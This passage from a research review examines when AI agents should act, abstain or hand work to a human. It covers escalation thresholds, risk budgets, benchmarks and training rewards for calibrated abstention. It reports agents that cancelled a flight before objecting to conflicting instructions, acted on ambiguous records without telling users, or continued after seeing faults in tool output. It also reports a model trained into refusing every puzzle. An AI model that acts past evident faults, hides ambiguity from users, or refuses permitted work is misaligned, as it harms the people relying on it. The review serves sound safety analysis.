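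Most actions may be much safer than a threshold requires, though. Suppose that 40 of the 50 actions each carry a 0.05 per cent risk and the other ten each carry 0.3 per cent. The risks add up to 2 + 3 = 5 per cent, so the agent could take all 50 and stay within the limit. A uniform limit of 0.1 per cent per action would send ten of them to a human unnecessarily. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) proposes a running ledger of total risk for agents that create other agents. Each approved action uses up part of a fixed total, and the chance of a catastrophe stays within that total provided that no action is riskier than its entry in the ledger. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) notes that the simplest guarantee is the same however one divides the total. A shop can therefore give the largest allowances to the steps where asking a human is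 most expensive.

Very low error rates are hard to verify. A shop would need to see about 3,000 actions in a row without an error to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.1 per cent. Models whose stated confidence is off by several percentage points can't reliably distinguish 99 per cent from 99.9. Reducing the number of actions that can do harm is usually more realistic than demanding more certainty about each one.

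### Errors that spread and errors that agents repair

Errors in a real task are rarely independent. How they cluster affects the chance of an error-free run, as Lin and colleagues' twenty-step example showed, but not the average number of errors. At an error rate of 1 per cent per action, a 50-action task averages half an error, so a shop that loses $40 on each error should expect to lose $20 per task however the errors cluster. Clustering reduces the expected loss only when one error does as much damage to a task as several.

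The limit of 0.1 per cent per action keeps the chance of any error in a 50-action task within 5 per cent, whether or not the errors are related, because that chance cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances. But the rate has to stay at 0.1 per cent throughout the task, and errors seem to make further errors more likely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) collects the evidence. In one coding system that used GPT-4, 90.5 per cent of edits eventually succeeded, but only 57.2 per cent did after a failed edit. Hard tasks produce more errors at every stage, which could explain part of this drop. But an experiment that planted mistakes in a model's earlier output also lowered its later accuracy, which task difficulty cannot explain.

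*The Horizon Gap* (2026) treats independence between steps as a useful but unconfirmed starting assumption. It concludes that long runs tend either to go well or to derail badly, for reasons that researchers cannot yet predict. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) avoids the problem by setting the threshold using whole tasks. It counts each complete run as a single case, so the steps within it can depend on one another in any way. The method still requires future tasks to resemble past ones.

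Agents also repair some of their own errors. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors in web and desktop tasks and found that agents fixed 725 of them without help, often within a few steps. They fixed 55 per cent on desktop tasks and 33 per cent on web tasks, though the two sets of errors came from different models. A human who steps in at every error therefore wastes much of that effort on errors the agent would have fixed anyway.

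Wang and colleagues use a simple calculation to show how much repairing errors matters. Suppose each step has a 3 per cent chance of introducing an error, and each step taken with an unrepaired error has a 5 per cent chance of causing an irreversible failure. If the agent never repairs errors, only about 10 per cent of runs complete 100 steps without an irreversible failure. At the same error rate, a 25 per cent chance of repairing the error at each step raises that to about 60 per cent.

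The evidence needed to repair an error is often available. Wang and colleagues had a language model read 95 failed runs in full. In 72 per cent of them, it found evidence in the record that contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. Because the sample included only failed runs, these figures don't show how often agents catch their mistakes.

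### Irreversible actions

*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions by what it takes to undo them. For the refund agent, looking up an order changes nothing, and marking a claim as approved is reversible because the agent can remove the mark. A payment to the wrong customer is compensable, since the shop can ask for the money back at some cost. An email that reveals one customer's address to another is irreversible. The paper argues that a better model or prompt cannot make an action easier to undo. A deployer has to change the tools or move the irreversible steps to the end.

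This also makes a limit on the whole task easier to meet. If only two of the 50 actions are irreversible, the shop can divide its 5 per cent limit between them, allowing each a 2.5 per cent risk instead of 0.1. That works only if a check before each one catches earlier mistakes. Without that check, an otherwise harmless early mistake, such as opening the wrong customer's record, still ends in a wrong payment. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) adds that an early irreversible action limits later corrections. The error cost in the escalation rule should therefore include the consequences for the rest of the task.

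An undo function helps only if someone knows to use it. In one part of *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told 13 agents that an action was reversible and gave them a tool to restore the record. Agents that had held back became more willing to act. Twelve acted even when a second record also matched the user's request, and 11 of those mentioned the ambiguity to the user in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

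### A threshold that moves

An agent in the middle of a task can also continue for a while and decide later whether to escalate. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, models this choice for a small language model that can hand its work to a stronger one. After each step, the small model has a probability b that its finished answer will be right. Let q be the chance that the stronger model is right, L the cost of a wrong answer, γ the cost of escalating, κ the cost of each further step, and n the number of steps left. Escalating now has an expected cost of γ + (1 − q)L, and finishing alone has an expected cost of nκ + (1 − b)L. The small model should therefore escalate when

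b < q − γ/L + nκ/L

If the helper is always right and further steps carry no penalty, the threshold is 1 − γ/L, as in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's rule. In Shaikh's simulation, q is 0.9, γ is 0.15, L is 1, κ is 0.002 and the task has 40 steps. The threshold starts at 0.828 and falls to 0.75 as fewer steps remain to be penalized.

This rule compares escalating now with never escalating. It ignores the option of taking one more step and deciding then, with more evidence. To include that option, Shaikh works backwards from the last step to find the best choice at each one. The resulting threshold is 0.02 near the start, rises gradually to 0.08, and jumps to 0.75 at the last step. A model that is 30 per cent confident halfway through should keep going, because another step adds a penalty of only 0.002 and may resolve its uncertainty. At the last step, a model with the same confidence should escalate,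 because it can't gather any more evidence. In the simulation, this policy escalated 40 per cent of tasks and got 96.0 per cent right. The simpler rule escalated 68 per cent, mostly at the first step, and got 93.4 per cent right.

The threshold does not always rise. When Shaikh made the penalty for each step ten times as large, the threshold stayed near 1 for the first half of the task, fell to about 0.20 and then rose again. An agent has more reason to hand over early when each step carries a large penalty, and more reason to wait when the steps are informative.

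In this model, only the final answer can do harm. A threshold of 0.02 would be dangerously low for an agent that issues a payment at step 10, because gathering more evidence afterward does not recover the money. Such an agent would need a high threshold for every irreversible action and could use a low one between them.

Shaikh's test on real models used a constant threshold, so only simulations support the moving threshold. A small coding model attempted 257 programming tasks and handed a task to a stronger model whenever its estimated chance of success fell below 0.5. This raised accuracy from 62 to 75 per cent without increasing the total text generated, because the small model abandoned failing attempts on average 29 per cent of the way through. The stronger model solved 81 per cent of all tasks but only 56 per cent of those the small model had failed. A deployer who puts the stronger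 model's overall success rate into the formula will therefore escalate too often.

### Whether the estimate improves during the task

Waiting is worthwhile only if the agent's estimate of its chance of success becomes more accurate as it works. In Shaikh's test, a statistical model made this estimate from the probabilities of the words that the small model produced. At first it was barely better than chance at separating successes from failures, but by the end it did so reasonably well.

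Models' own estimates of their success are less reliable. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* reports an experiment in which ten models worked on software tasks with up to 70 tool calls and estimated their chance of success after every call. All of them were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. In the early steps, the Sonnet models got better at telling future successes from failures, but by the end they were worse at it than when they started, because their confidence also rose on tasks they went on to fail. Reasoning models did no better than the others. The newest models tested were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, so later ones may differ.

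Some models can learn from failure within a single conversation. In the same study's contract experiment, each of nine coding contracts paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and a model could complete only about half of them. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half and making a profit. GPT-4.1's acceptance rate barely changed, and it roughly broke even.

Overconfidence can also hide the need for help. Shaikh added misleading cases to the simulation, in which a failing attempt looked successful. Accuracy fell from 95 to 86 per cent, and the escalation rate from 47 to 37 per cent. A deployer who saw fewer escalations might conclude that the agent was improving.

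### Whether agents stop when they should

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The tasks in each pair are identical except for one change that makes it wrong to go ahead, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or conflicting records. A model passes a pair only if it goes ahead with the sound task and either refuses the faulty one or asks about it. A model that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero.

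Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5 per cent, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4, and the average was 45.7. On average, the models handled 80.6 per cent of the sound tasks correctly but only 59.1 per cent of the faulty ones.

The two leaders reached almost the same score in different ways. Gemini was right on 90.5 per cent of sound tasks and 65.4 per cent of faulty ones, while Claude was right on 76.5 and 79.0 per cent. If half of a deployer's tasks are faulty, Claude is the better choice if a failure to stop is at least slightly worse than a failure to act. If only a tenth are faulty, Claude is better only if a failure to stop is more than nine times as bad. The benchmark does not specify how bad each kind of error is, so its ranking cannot show which model suits a particular deployer.

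The models were no more careful when their actions would change something, although an agent that weighed the consequences of mistakes would be. Among tasks where they should have stopped, they refused 63 per cent of those that would have changed data or sent something and 62 per cent of those that only asked for information. In 2.6 per cent of runs, models acted first and objected afterwards. For example, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. GPT-5.1 acted before objecting in about a tenth of the faulty tasks that involved a real change.

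In 74 per cent of the failures where the fault emerged only during the work, the model had already seen the fault in a tool's output and continued anyway, so the cause was often not a lack of information.

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, found a similar gap with three tests built from the same 328 situations. Models recognised the danger more than 98 per cent of the time when the researchers described a risky action in general terms, such as deleting files without checking whether they matter. They recognised it 60 to 88 per cent of the time when shown the full record of an agent taking the action. When placed in the same situation just before the risky step, the models behaved safely only 5 to 26 per cent of the time.

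Those last figures exaggerate how reckless the models were. Tang and colleagues selected situations in which agents had already done something risky, and agents passed only if they received the highest safety score. The recognition tests also contained only risky actions, so a model that called everything dangerous would have passed them. Adding safety guidelines to the prompt raised the average rate of safe behaviour across eight models from 14 to 45 per cent. It reached 69 per cent when a second copy of the model reviewed each proposed action with the help of a general description of the situation. The models could evidently use what they knew about risk when they were asked to consider it separately.

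Tang and colleagues' models date from 2023 to early 2025, and the newest models do much better on at least one kind of task. Zhao and colleagues asked agents to carry out requests such as cancelling a named customer's flight reservation. In some runs, the search results displayed one matching reservation but gave the total as two. Across 36 earlier agents, the agent went ahead in 80 per cent of runs when only one reservation existed, 54 per cent when the results counted a second without displaying it, and 20 per cent when they displayed both. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra opened the second reservation every time and then cancelled neither. They went ahead in at least 96 per cent of runs when there was only one reservation, so they were not simply more cautious overall.

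These models looked before they acted or escalated, a step that the choice between the two leaves out. Looking takes almost no effort, but its value depends on what the tools return. When the search returned only the first match and gave no sign of a second, the same three models went ahead in 93 to 100 per cent of runs. Zhao and colleagues prove that if every lookup gives the same result whether there are one or two matches, no agent can act less often when there are two than when there is one until it asks the user. A stricter threshold would then only make the agent ask more often in both cases. In a simulated shop, they added a second customer with the same name and postcode, and earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations when the lookup returned that customer first. A lookup that also checked the street address kept task completion close to its level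 with a single customer, provided that the user knew the address and gave it truthfully.

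## Training models to apply the costs they are given

The fine-tuned model in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiments could apply a stated cost ratio to a probability given in the prompt, but it made up a probability when the prompt didn't give one. Most agents have to estimate the probability themselves. Researchers have tried to train models to combine their own estimates with stated costs, mainly through reinforcement learning. In this method, the model gives several responses to each question, a program scores them, and training makes higher-scoring responses more likely.

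### One penalty, one tradeoff

The usual training reward, like most tests, gives nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. After Llama 3.1 8B was trained with this reward on factual questions, with retrieved documents to read, its wrong answers fell from 43.5 to 19.4 per cent of all questions, and its right answers rose from 48.8 to 56.6 per cent.

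*TIAR* (2026) points out that these scores fix the threshold for answering at 0.5, whatever the deployer wants. Wei and colleagues also tried scoring an abstention at −0.5, which lowers the threshold to 0.25, and at 0.5, which raises it to 0.75. The model abstained on 15 per cent of questions with the first score and 34 per cent with the second, compared with 24 per cent under the original reward.

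The best training reward for abstaining depends on the deployer's costs. The paper concludes that 0 is best, but its main measure, right answers minus wrong ones, also values an abstention at 0. If an abstention is instead worth half a point, the model trained with a half-point reward scores 51.6 points per 100 questions, against 49.2 for the model trained with 0.

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a separate model for each penalty, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. The table shows their results for a 4-billion-parameter model on difficult school mathematics problems.

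| Penalty per error | Threshold | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 results in about 19 fewer right answers and about 2.5 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. This tradeoff is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about 7.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good, so it makes sense at a penalty of 10 but not at 5. At each penalty, the model trained for that penalty was the best of the five or close to it.

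Training can make a model too cautious, though. A model trained on logic puzzles with a penalty of 20 abstained on all of them. With a penalty of 10, the model at one point in training abstained on 97 per cent of the easy puzzles, but this later fell to about 10 per cent. Stopping training at the earlier point would have left the developer with a nearly useless model.

A deployer whose costs change has to train another model or keep several. The online shop would need one model for coats and another for socks. Retraining with a different reward may not work. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of questions a TruthRL model answered barely changed when it was retrained with different scores for abstaining.

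Zhang and colleagues also examined what TruthRL had taught the models. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, the original model had wrongly answered about 84 per cent of the questions that the TruthRL models declined. When the researchers instead used a strong outside measure of confidence to decide which of the original model's answers to withhold, 85 per cent of the withheld answers were wrong. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from giving more right answers. A fall in errors after this kind of training is therefore weak evidence that a model has become better at declining the questions it would get wrong.

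### Why varying the target failed at first

An alternative is to train one model on many penalties and state the current one in the prompt. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* and called it Explicit Risk Thresholding (ERT). For each training question, they drew a confidence target t at random between 0 and 1, stated it in Kalai and colleagues' wording, and scored the response with the matching penalty of t/(1 − t).

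The trained model abstained about equally often at every target. It also abstained too often when t was 0, when it should have answered everything. The researchers blamed the random targets, which they thought made the training signal too noisy for the model to learn a consistent strategy.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, from October 2026, gives a more specific explanation. ERT used GRPO, a common training algorithm that takes each response's reward, subtracts the average reward for its group of responses, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. The resulting number, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the response.

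Suppose the model responds to a question eight times, giving two wrong answers and abstaining six times. At a target of 0.5, a wrong answer scores −1, so the average reward is −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. At a target of 0.9, a wrong answer scores −9, so the average reward is −2.25 and the standard deviation is 3.897.

| Response | Target | Reward | Reward minus average | After dividing |
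|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 0.5 | −1 | −0.75 | −1.73 |
| Wrong answer | 0.9 | −9 | −6.75 | −1.73 |
| Abstention | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Abstention | 0.9 | 0 | 2.25 | 0.58 |

The penalty is nine times as large at the higher target, but the standard deviation is too, so dividing by it cancels the difference. The same happens in any group with only two different rewards. Training still teaches the model that being right is better than abstaining and that abstaining is better than being wrong, but not by how much. If all eight responses get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

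A group conveys the tradeoff only if it includes right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. With four right answers, two wrong ones and two abstentions, an abstention has an advantage of −0.30 at a target of 0.5 and 0.42 at a target of 0.9. Training then discourages abstaining at the lower target and encourages it at the higher one, which is correct when two-thirds of the model's answers to a question are right. But groups with all three outcomes were rare during training and became rarer.

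Two further experiments support this explanation. When the researchers restored the division in their own improved method, the model again behaved almost identically at every target. Doubling the group size to 16, which should produce more groups with all three outcomes, did not fix the problem in ERT. The division may also explain why changing the score for abstaining made so little difference to Zhang and colleagues' models, since TruthRL uses it too.

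### Repairing the reward

The improved method, RLEC, subtracts the average but does not divide. This preserves the size of the penalty, but a few questions with high targets could dominate training and make it unstable, because a wrong answer loses 9 points at a target of 0.9 and 99 points at 0.99.

RLEC therefore multiplies every reward by (1 − t)^b, where b is a number that the developer chooses. (The paper writes p for the target.) The rewards become

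right answer: (1 − t)^b

wrong answer: −t × (1 − t)^(b − 1)

abstention: 0

If the model's chance of being right is q, the expected reward for answering is (1 − t)^(b − 1) × (q − t). This is positive exactly when q is above t, so b changes how much each target influences training but not whether the model should answer.

| b | Right, target 0.5 | Wrong, target 0.5 | Right, target 0.9 | Wrong, target 0.9 |
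|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −9 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0.32 | −2.85 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.9 |

With b fixed at 0, the model learned early to distinguish targets, but its abstention rate swung sharply during training. With b fixed at 1, it hardly distinguished them. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026), which used the same rewards as b = 1, explains part of the difficulty. With these rewards, a right answer always scores exactly 1 point more than a wrong one. If every response in a group is an answer, raising the target lowers all the rewards by the same amount, and subtracting the group's average removes the change.

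RLEC raises b steadily from 0 to 1 during training, so the model gets a strong signal early and smaller, steadier updates later. This schedule seems to matter less than removing the division. A constant b of 0.5 took longer to separate the targets but ended with slightly better abstention scores. The researchers preferred the schedule because it best preserved the model's ability to answer questions, though its advantage over b = 0.5 was only about 0.2 percentage points across all test questions.

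### How well RLEC follows the target

The researchers trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 examples. Half were mathematics problems, and half were questions about supplied paragraphs, some of which lacked the facts needed to answer. The targets in training ranged from 0 to 0.9. The tests covered mathematics, science and factual knowledge.

As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the smaller model's abstention rate rose from about 19 to 49 per cent, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 per cent. Models trained with ERT, TruthRL or ordinary right-or-wrong rewards barely changed. When RLEC's model had to answer every question, it got 57.4 per cent right, compared with 58.2 per cent after ordinary training, so learning to abstain reduced its accuracy only slightly.

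But 81 per cent accuracy is well below the 90 per cent requested. At the matching penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer, the model's answers lose an average of 0.9 points each, so under the deployer's stated penalty it would have done better to abstain on every question.

The larger model came much closer. With all the test questions pooled, its accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 0.1 percentage points over ten targets from 0 to 90 per cent, so it cannot have fallen short of any one of them by more than about 1.5 points. But the pooled figure hides large failures on particular subjects. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the model fell short by an average of 37 points. It could answer only 8 per cent of those questions correctly and abstained on far too few of the rest. A shop that trained an agent on ordinary refund claims could have the same problem with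 an unfamiliar kind of fraud.

RLEC also responded to small changes in the target. On competition mathematics problems, the abstention rate rose fairly smoothly as the researchers increased the target in steps of 0.01, and the trend continued up to 0.95, beyond the targets used in training.

Other experiments suggest that removing the division is not enough. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single mathematics model with the penalty stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points as the penalty increased from 0 to 10, compared with 34 points across their separately trained models. They used a version of GRPO without the division for their logic puzzles. If they also used it for mathematics, the division cannot explain this weak response.

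Their explanation is that ignoring the prompt is an easy shortcut. The stated penalties averaged 3.6, and a model can do reasonably well by acting as if the penalty were always 3.6, which implies a threshold of 0.78. A model they trained on a constant penalty of 3.6 did slightly better than the one trained on varying penalties.

Terven and colleagues got an even weaker response from a model with 14 billion parameters. When they raised the target from 0.65 to 0.85, the share of questions it answered fell by 2.0 percentage points. The share fell by 2.2 points in a comparison model that saw the same varying targets in its prompts but always received rewards based on 0.75. The small response therefore seems to have come from the wording of the prompt rather than the varying rewards. Their result fits RLEC's failure with b fixed at 1, although they also trained on far fewer questions, 504 per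 run.

Terven and colleagues ran each kind of training three times. Varying the reward with the target improved the score in two runs and lowered it in the third. RLEC trained each version only once, so part of the difference between its versions could be due to chance. Chance probably doesn't explain the separation between targets, which is large and consistent across two model sizes, but nobody has yet shown that other developers can reproduce it reliably.

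### Training the probability instead of the decision

Wu, Liu and colleagues responded to ERT's failure by removing the target from the prompt. Their model gives an answer and states its probability p of being right, and the training program works out what would happen at every possible target. At targets below p the answer would stand, and at targets above p the model would abstain. After rescaling the rewards to lie between −1 and 1, they averaged them over all the targets, which gives

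2pv − p²

where v is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p equals q. The model therefore does best by reporting its probability honestly, and every response teaches it something about every target. On very hard mathematics problems, training with this reward raised the area under the ROC curve for the model's stated confidence from 0.72 to 0.90.

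*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also trains confidence scores for several tolerances at once, but expresses each tolerance as a maximum error rate. Its method repeatedly finds the threshold that lets the model answer the most questions without exceeding that rate, then rewards scores that fall on the correct side of the threshold.

The RLEC paper compares its method with a model trained on the same 2pv − p² reward, with a separate program withholding answers whose stated confidence was below the target. Averaged over the targets, the stated-confidence method scored more points per question at 4 billion parameters (0.235 against 0.214), and RLEC scored more at 30 billion (0.261 against 0.236). Neither method is clearly better on these results. RLEC does not require the deployer to build a separate program, but a model that states its confidence is easier to check.

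### Learning from the model's own probabilities

These methods reward right answers, so they need questions whose answers a program can check. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) avoided this requirement in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* by fine-tuning six small models, with roughly 2 to 12 billion parameters, on examples. They wanted to teach the models to choose the action that follows from their own probability estimates.

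The researchers took ten cases from each of 20 public datasets, on subjects such as loan defaults, student dropout and machine failure, and described each case in prose. A model first estimated the probability of the event five times from the evidence alone. In a new conversation, it received the same evidence with the costs of the two possible errors, then gave a probability and a decision.

Each case appeared with five pairs of costs, ranging from a false positive being ten times as bad as a false negative to the reverse. The researchers expressed each pair in eight ways, which they call framings. Here are four framings of the same tradeoff.

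| Framing | What the model chooses between |
|---|---|
| Insurance | Paying 100 for protection that pays out 1,100 if the event happens, or going without |
| Bet | Staking 100 to win 1,000 if the event happens, or declining |
| Fee | Taking 100 for certain, or 1,100 only if the event happens |
| Ratio | Acting or holding, when missing the event is ten times as costly as acting unnecessarily |

In all four versions, the model should buy, bet, choose the uncertain fee or act when the probability of the event is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. This threshold never appears in the prompt. The insurance version requires care with the baseline, as Elkan warned. An uninsured loss is 1,100, but protection would have cost 100, so going without it by mistake costs an extra 1,000.

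Before training, the models made two kinds of mistake. When they answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same response. They also changed their probabilities once they saw the payoffs, which Yamin and colleagues call belief distortion. After allowing for ordinary variation between repeated answers, the typical change was 16 to 24 percentage points. Like jurors' coherence shifts, this can make a bad decision look consistent, because the decision fits the new probability but not the evidence.

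The training examples paired each model's original probability with the decision it implied under the stated costs. Some contained only the probability and the decision, while others also showed the reasoning and the calculation. The examples never used the actual outcomes of the cases, so they could make a model's decisions consistent with its probabilities but could not make those probabilities more accurate.

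### New subjects and new framings

Yamin and colleagues kept five of the 20 subjects out of training. For five of the six models trained to answer directly, the share of decisions that contradicted the stated probability differed by no more than 3 percentage points between new and familiar subjects. For the sixth, the share was lower on new subjects. Models that learned the rule from subjects such as loans and machines could therefore apply it to subjects they had not practised on.

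Models did much worse on framings that were left out of training. The researchers tested this by removing two framings at a time. Models did better when a similar framing remained, such as a trading contract with the same structure as the removed bet. When the researchers removed both members of a similar pair, models trained to answer directly still contradicted their own probabilities in 16 to 43 per cent of decisions, although each did better than before training.

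A new subject leaves the calculation the same, but a new framing requires the model to work out again which numbers represent the two errors. In the insurance example the model pays 100, and in the fee example it receives 100. A model that has learned to treat the certain amount as a cost will get the fee example wrong even if its arithmetic is correct. The worked examples probably encouraged such shortcuts, because each one showed the calculation only for its own framing.

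Training with reasoning gave the most consistent decisions on familiar framings, with error rates below 2 per cent for three of the larger models. Those three already had error rates of only 5 to 8 per cent when prompted to reason step by step, so they had less room to improve. On entirely new framings, three models did worse after this training than with the prompt alone. A deployer who trains an agent on one way of stating costs should test it on others, because the training may have replaced a method that worked more generally.

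Belief distortion followed the opposite pattern. Training models to answer directly reduced it to between 2 and 12 points. New framings raised it by at most 2 points, but the distortion was two to three times as large on new subjects as on familiar ones. An agent may therefore apply the costs correctly to an unfamiliar kind of case but still let them influence its estimate of the facts. The shop can test for this by asking the agent for the probability with and without the costs and comparing the answers.

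### Noticing that a cost is missing

An instruction can also leave out one of the costs. If a college tells an agent that failing to help a student who then drops out costs 1,000 but doesn't say what unnecessary support costs, the agent can't derive a threshold from the instruction. To test whether models detect such gaps, Yamin and colleagues removed one or both costs from half of the prompts. They replaced each missing cost with an irrelevant sentence of about the same length, such as "The intervention takes about 45 minutes to carry out." A model therefore couldn't detect the gap from the prompt's length or a lack of numbers.

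The model had to say which cost was missing, if any, and decide only when it had both. When the untrained models answered directly, they identified the situation correctly in 11 to 43 per cent of cases. They would have scored 50 per cent by always saying that nothing was missing. Reasoning or a worked example in the prompt helped the larger models, but none exceeded 87 per cent.

After training on short answers, the smallest Gemma model was right 85 per cent of the time. The other five models were right at least 93 per cent of the time, and the best reached 99.7 per cent. Training with reasoning worked less well for this task, with models right 59 to 93 per cent of the time.

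The models trained on short answers learned to spot missing costs, but when a prompt gave both costs, their decisions still contradicted their own probabilities 12 to 27 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore divided the work between two trained versions of each model. The first, called the gate, checks whether a cost is missing. If one is, the gate names it and stops. Otherwise it passes the case to the second version, which reasons through the decision. For five of the six models, this combination identified the situation correctly, and made the right decision where one was possible, in 88 to 99 per cent of cases. For the smallest Gemma model, it did slightly worse than a single trained model.

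The gate had an easier task than a deployed agent would. Every prompt asked whether there was enough information and listed the possible gaps, and half of the prompts were complete. A refund agent normally receives a policy and a claim, and nobody asks it whether the policy is complete. A deployer could ask that question in a separate step before the agent decides, but would need to test the gate on the policies its agent uses, where a cost may be vague or implied rather than missing.

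## Applying the threshold outside the model

A deployer can apply a threshold in ordinary code instead of relying on the model to do it. The agent can give each proposed action a score, and the code can compare that score with the threshold and either allow the action or send it to a person. The code should sit between the agent and the payment system so that no refund can bypass it. This check works the same way however the shop words its prompt, and the shop can change its tolerance by editing one number.

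RiskEval showed that applying the penalty rule to a model's stated confidence in this way improves results but doesn't correct overconfidence. The shop can avoid this problem by choosing the threshold from the agent's record on claims whose outcomes the shop knows.

### Choosing a threshold from reviewed cases

Suppose the shop wants no more than 10 per cent of refunds to be wrong. It picks 600 recent claims at random, has employees establish which were valid, and has the agent score each one. The score doesn't have to be a true probability, as long as valid claims tend to score higher than invalid ones.

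Before looking at the results, the shop lists the thresholds it would consider. For each one, it counts the refunds the agent would have made and how many would have been wrong. It then calculates an upper confidence bound on the error rate, which allows for chance variation in the sample. For example, if the true error rate were 8.8 per cent, a sample of 300 refunds would contain 18 or fewer errors only 5 per cent of the time, so the 95 per cent upper bound for 18 errors in 300 is 8.8 per cent.

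| Refund above | Refunds | Wrong refunds | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 2 | 2.0% | 6.2% |
| 0.9 | 200 | 8 | 4.0% | 7.1% |
| 0.85 | 300 | 18 | 6.0% | 8.8% |
| 0.8 | 400 | 36 | 9.0% | 11.7% |

The shop starts with the strictest threshold and works down until a bound exceeds 10 per cent. Here it chooses 0.85 and sends lower-scoring claims to employees. The observed error rate at 0.8 is within the cap, but the sample is too small to rule out a true rate above it. If the strictest threshold had failed, employees would have to handle every claim.

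This procedure is a simple case of a method that *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) develops for machine learning in general. Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by luck. *Learn then Test* shows that fixing the order in advance and stopping at the first failure prevents this. The shop could instead test the four thresholds in any order and divide the 5 per cent risk equally among them, but each would then have to pass at 1.25 per cent.

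### What the guarantee covers

Learn then Test guarantees at most a 5 per cent chance of selecting a threshold whose true error rate is above the cap, where the chance comes from which claims happen to be sampled. The guarantee holds even if the agent's scores are poor, but it requires the reviewed claims to be independent draws from the same population as future claims. It does not apply to individual claims, and a shop whose threshold meets the cap can still have an error rate above it in some weeks.

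A related method, conformal risk control, makes a weaker promise. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states it as a limit on the expected loss, averaged over both the possible samples and the next case. Some shops could therefore exceed the limit as long as others stay far enough below it. The method chooses the most permissive threshold for which

(wrong refunds + 1) / (claims in the sample + 1) ≤ limit

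The denominator includes claims that the agent did not pay. With 600 claims and a 10 per cent limit, the formula allows 59 wrong refunds. If the agent paid 400 of the claims, 15 per cent of its refunds could be wrong.

Conformal risk control can't simply use the share of refunds that are wrong as its loss, because its proof requires the loss to move in only one direction as the threshold changes. Lowering the threshold never reduces the number of wrong refunds, but their share of all refunds may rise or fall. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) shows that without this condition the loss can exceed the limit by an arbitrary amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to procedures whose choice of threshold is stable when the sample changes slightly. Learn then Test requires neither condition, so it suits the shop's cap better.

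*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that operate a phone. A separate model scores the risk of each tap or swipe before the agent makes it, and the system blocks actions that score above the threshold. After a block, another model decides whether to stop, reconsider or ask the user. The paper describes a 1 per cent budget as keeping harmful actions to 1 per cent of those the agent carries out on its own. However, its formula limits them to 1 per cent of all the actions the agent proposes, including those the system blocks. If the system blocked half of the proposals, up to 2 per cent of the actions it allowed could be harmful.

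On 150 risky tasks, CORA scored 85 per cent for judging when to intervene, against 44 per cent for another model acting as a critic, on a measure that combines missed and unnecessary interventions. But its harm rate was 4.4 per cent, compared with 3.6 per cent for AutoGLM, an agent with no such safeguard. The guarantee did not apply to these tasks because they came from outside the calibration data. CORA intervened unnecessarily 19 per cent of the time on the risky tasks and 0.4 per cent of the time on ordinary ones.

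*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) applies the same idea to how an agent chooses its actions, using data from a policy already known to be safe.

### How many cases a low cap needs

A short record without errors is weak evidence that an agent's error rate is low. An agent with a true error rate of 1 per cent has a 0.99^n chance of making no errors in n cases. This chance falls below 5 per cent at n = 299, so the shop needs about 300 error-free refunds to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent. For a cap of 5 per cent it needs 59, and for a cap of 10 per cent it needs 29.

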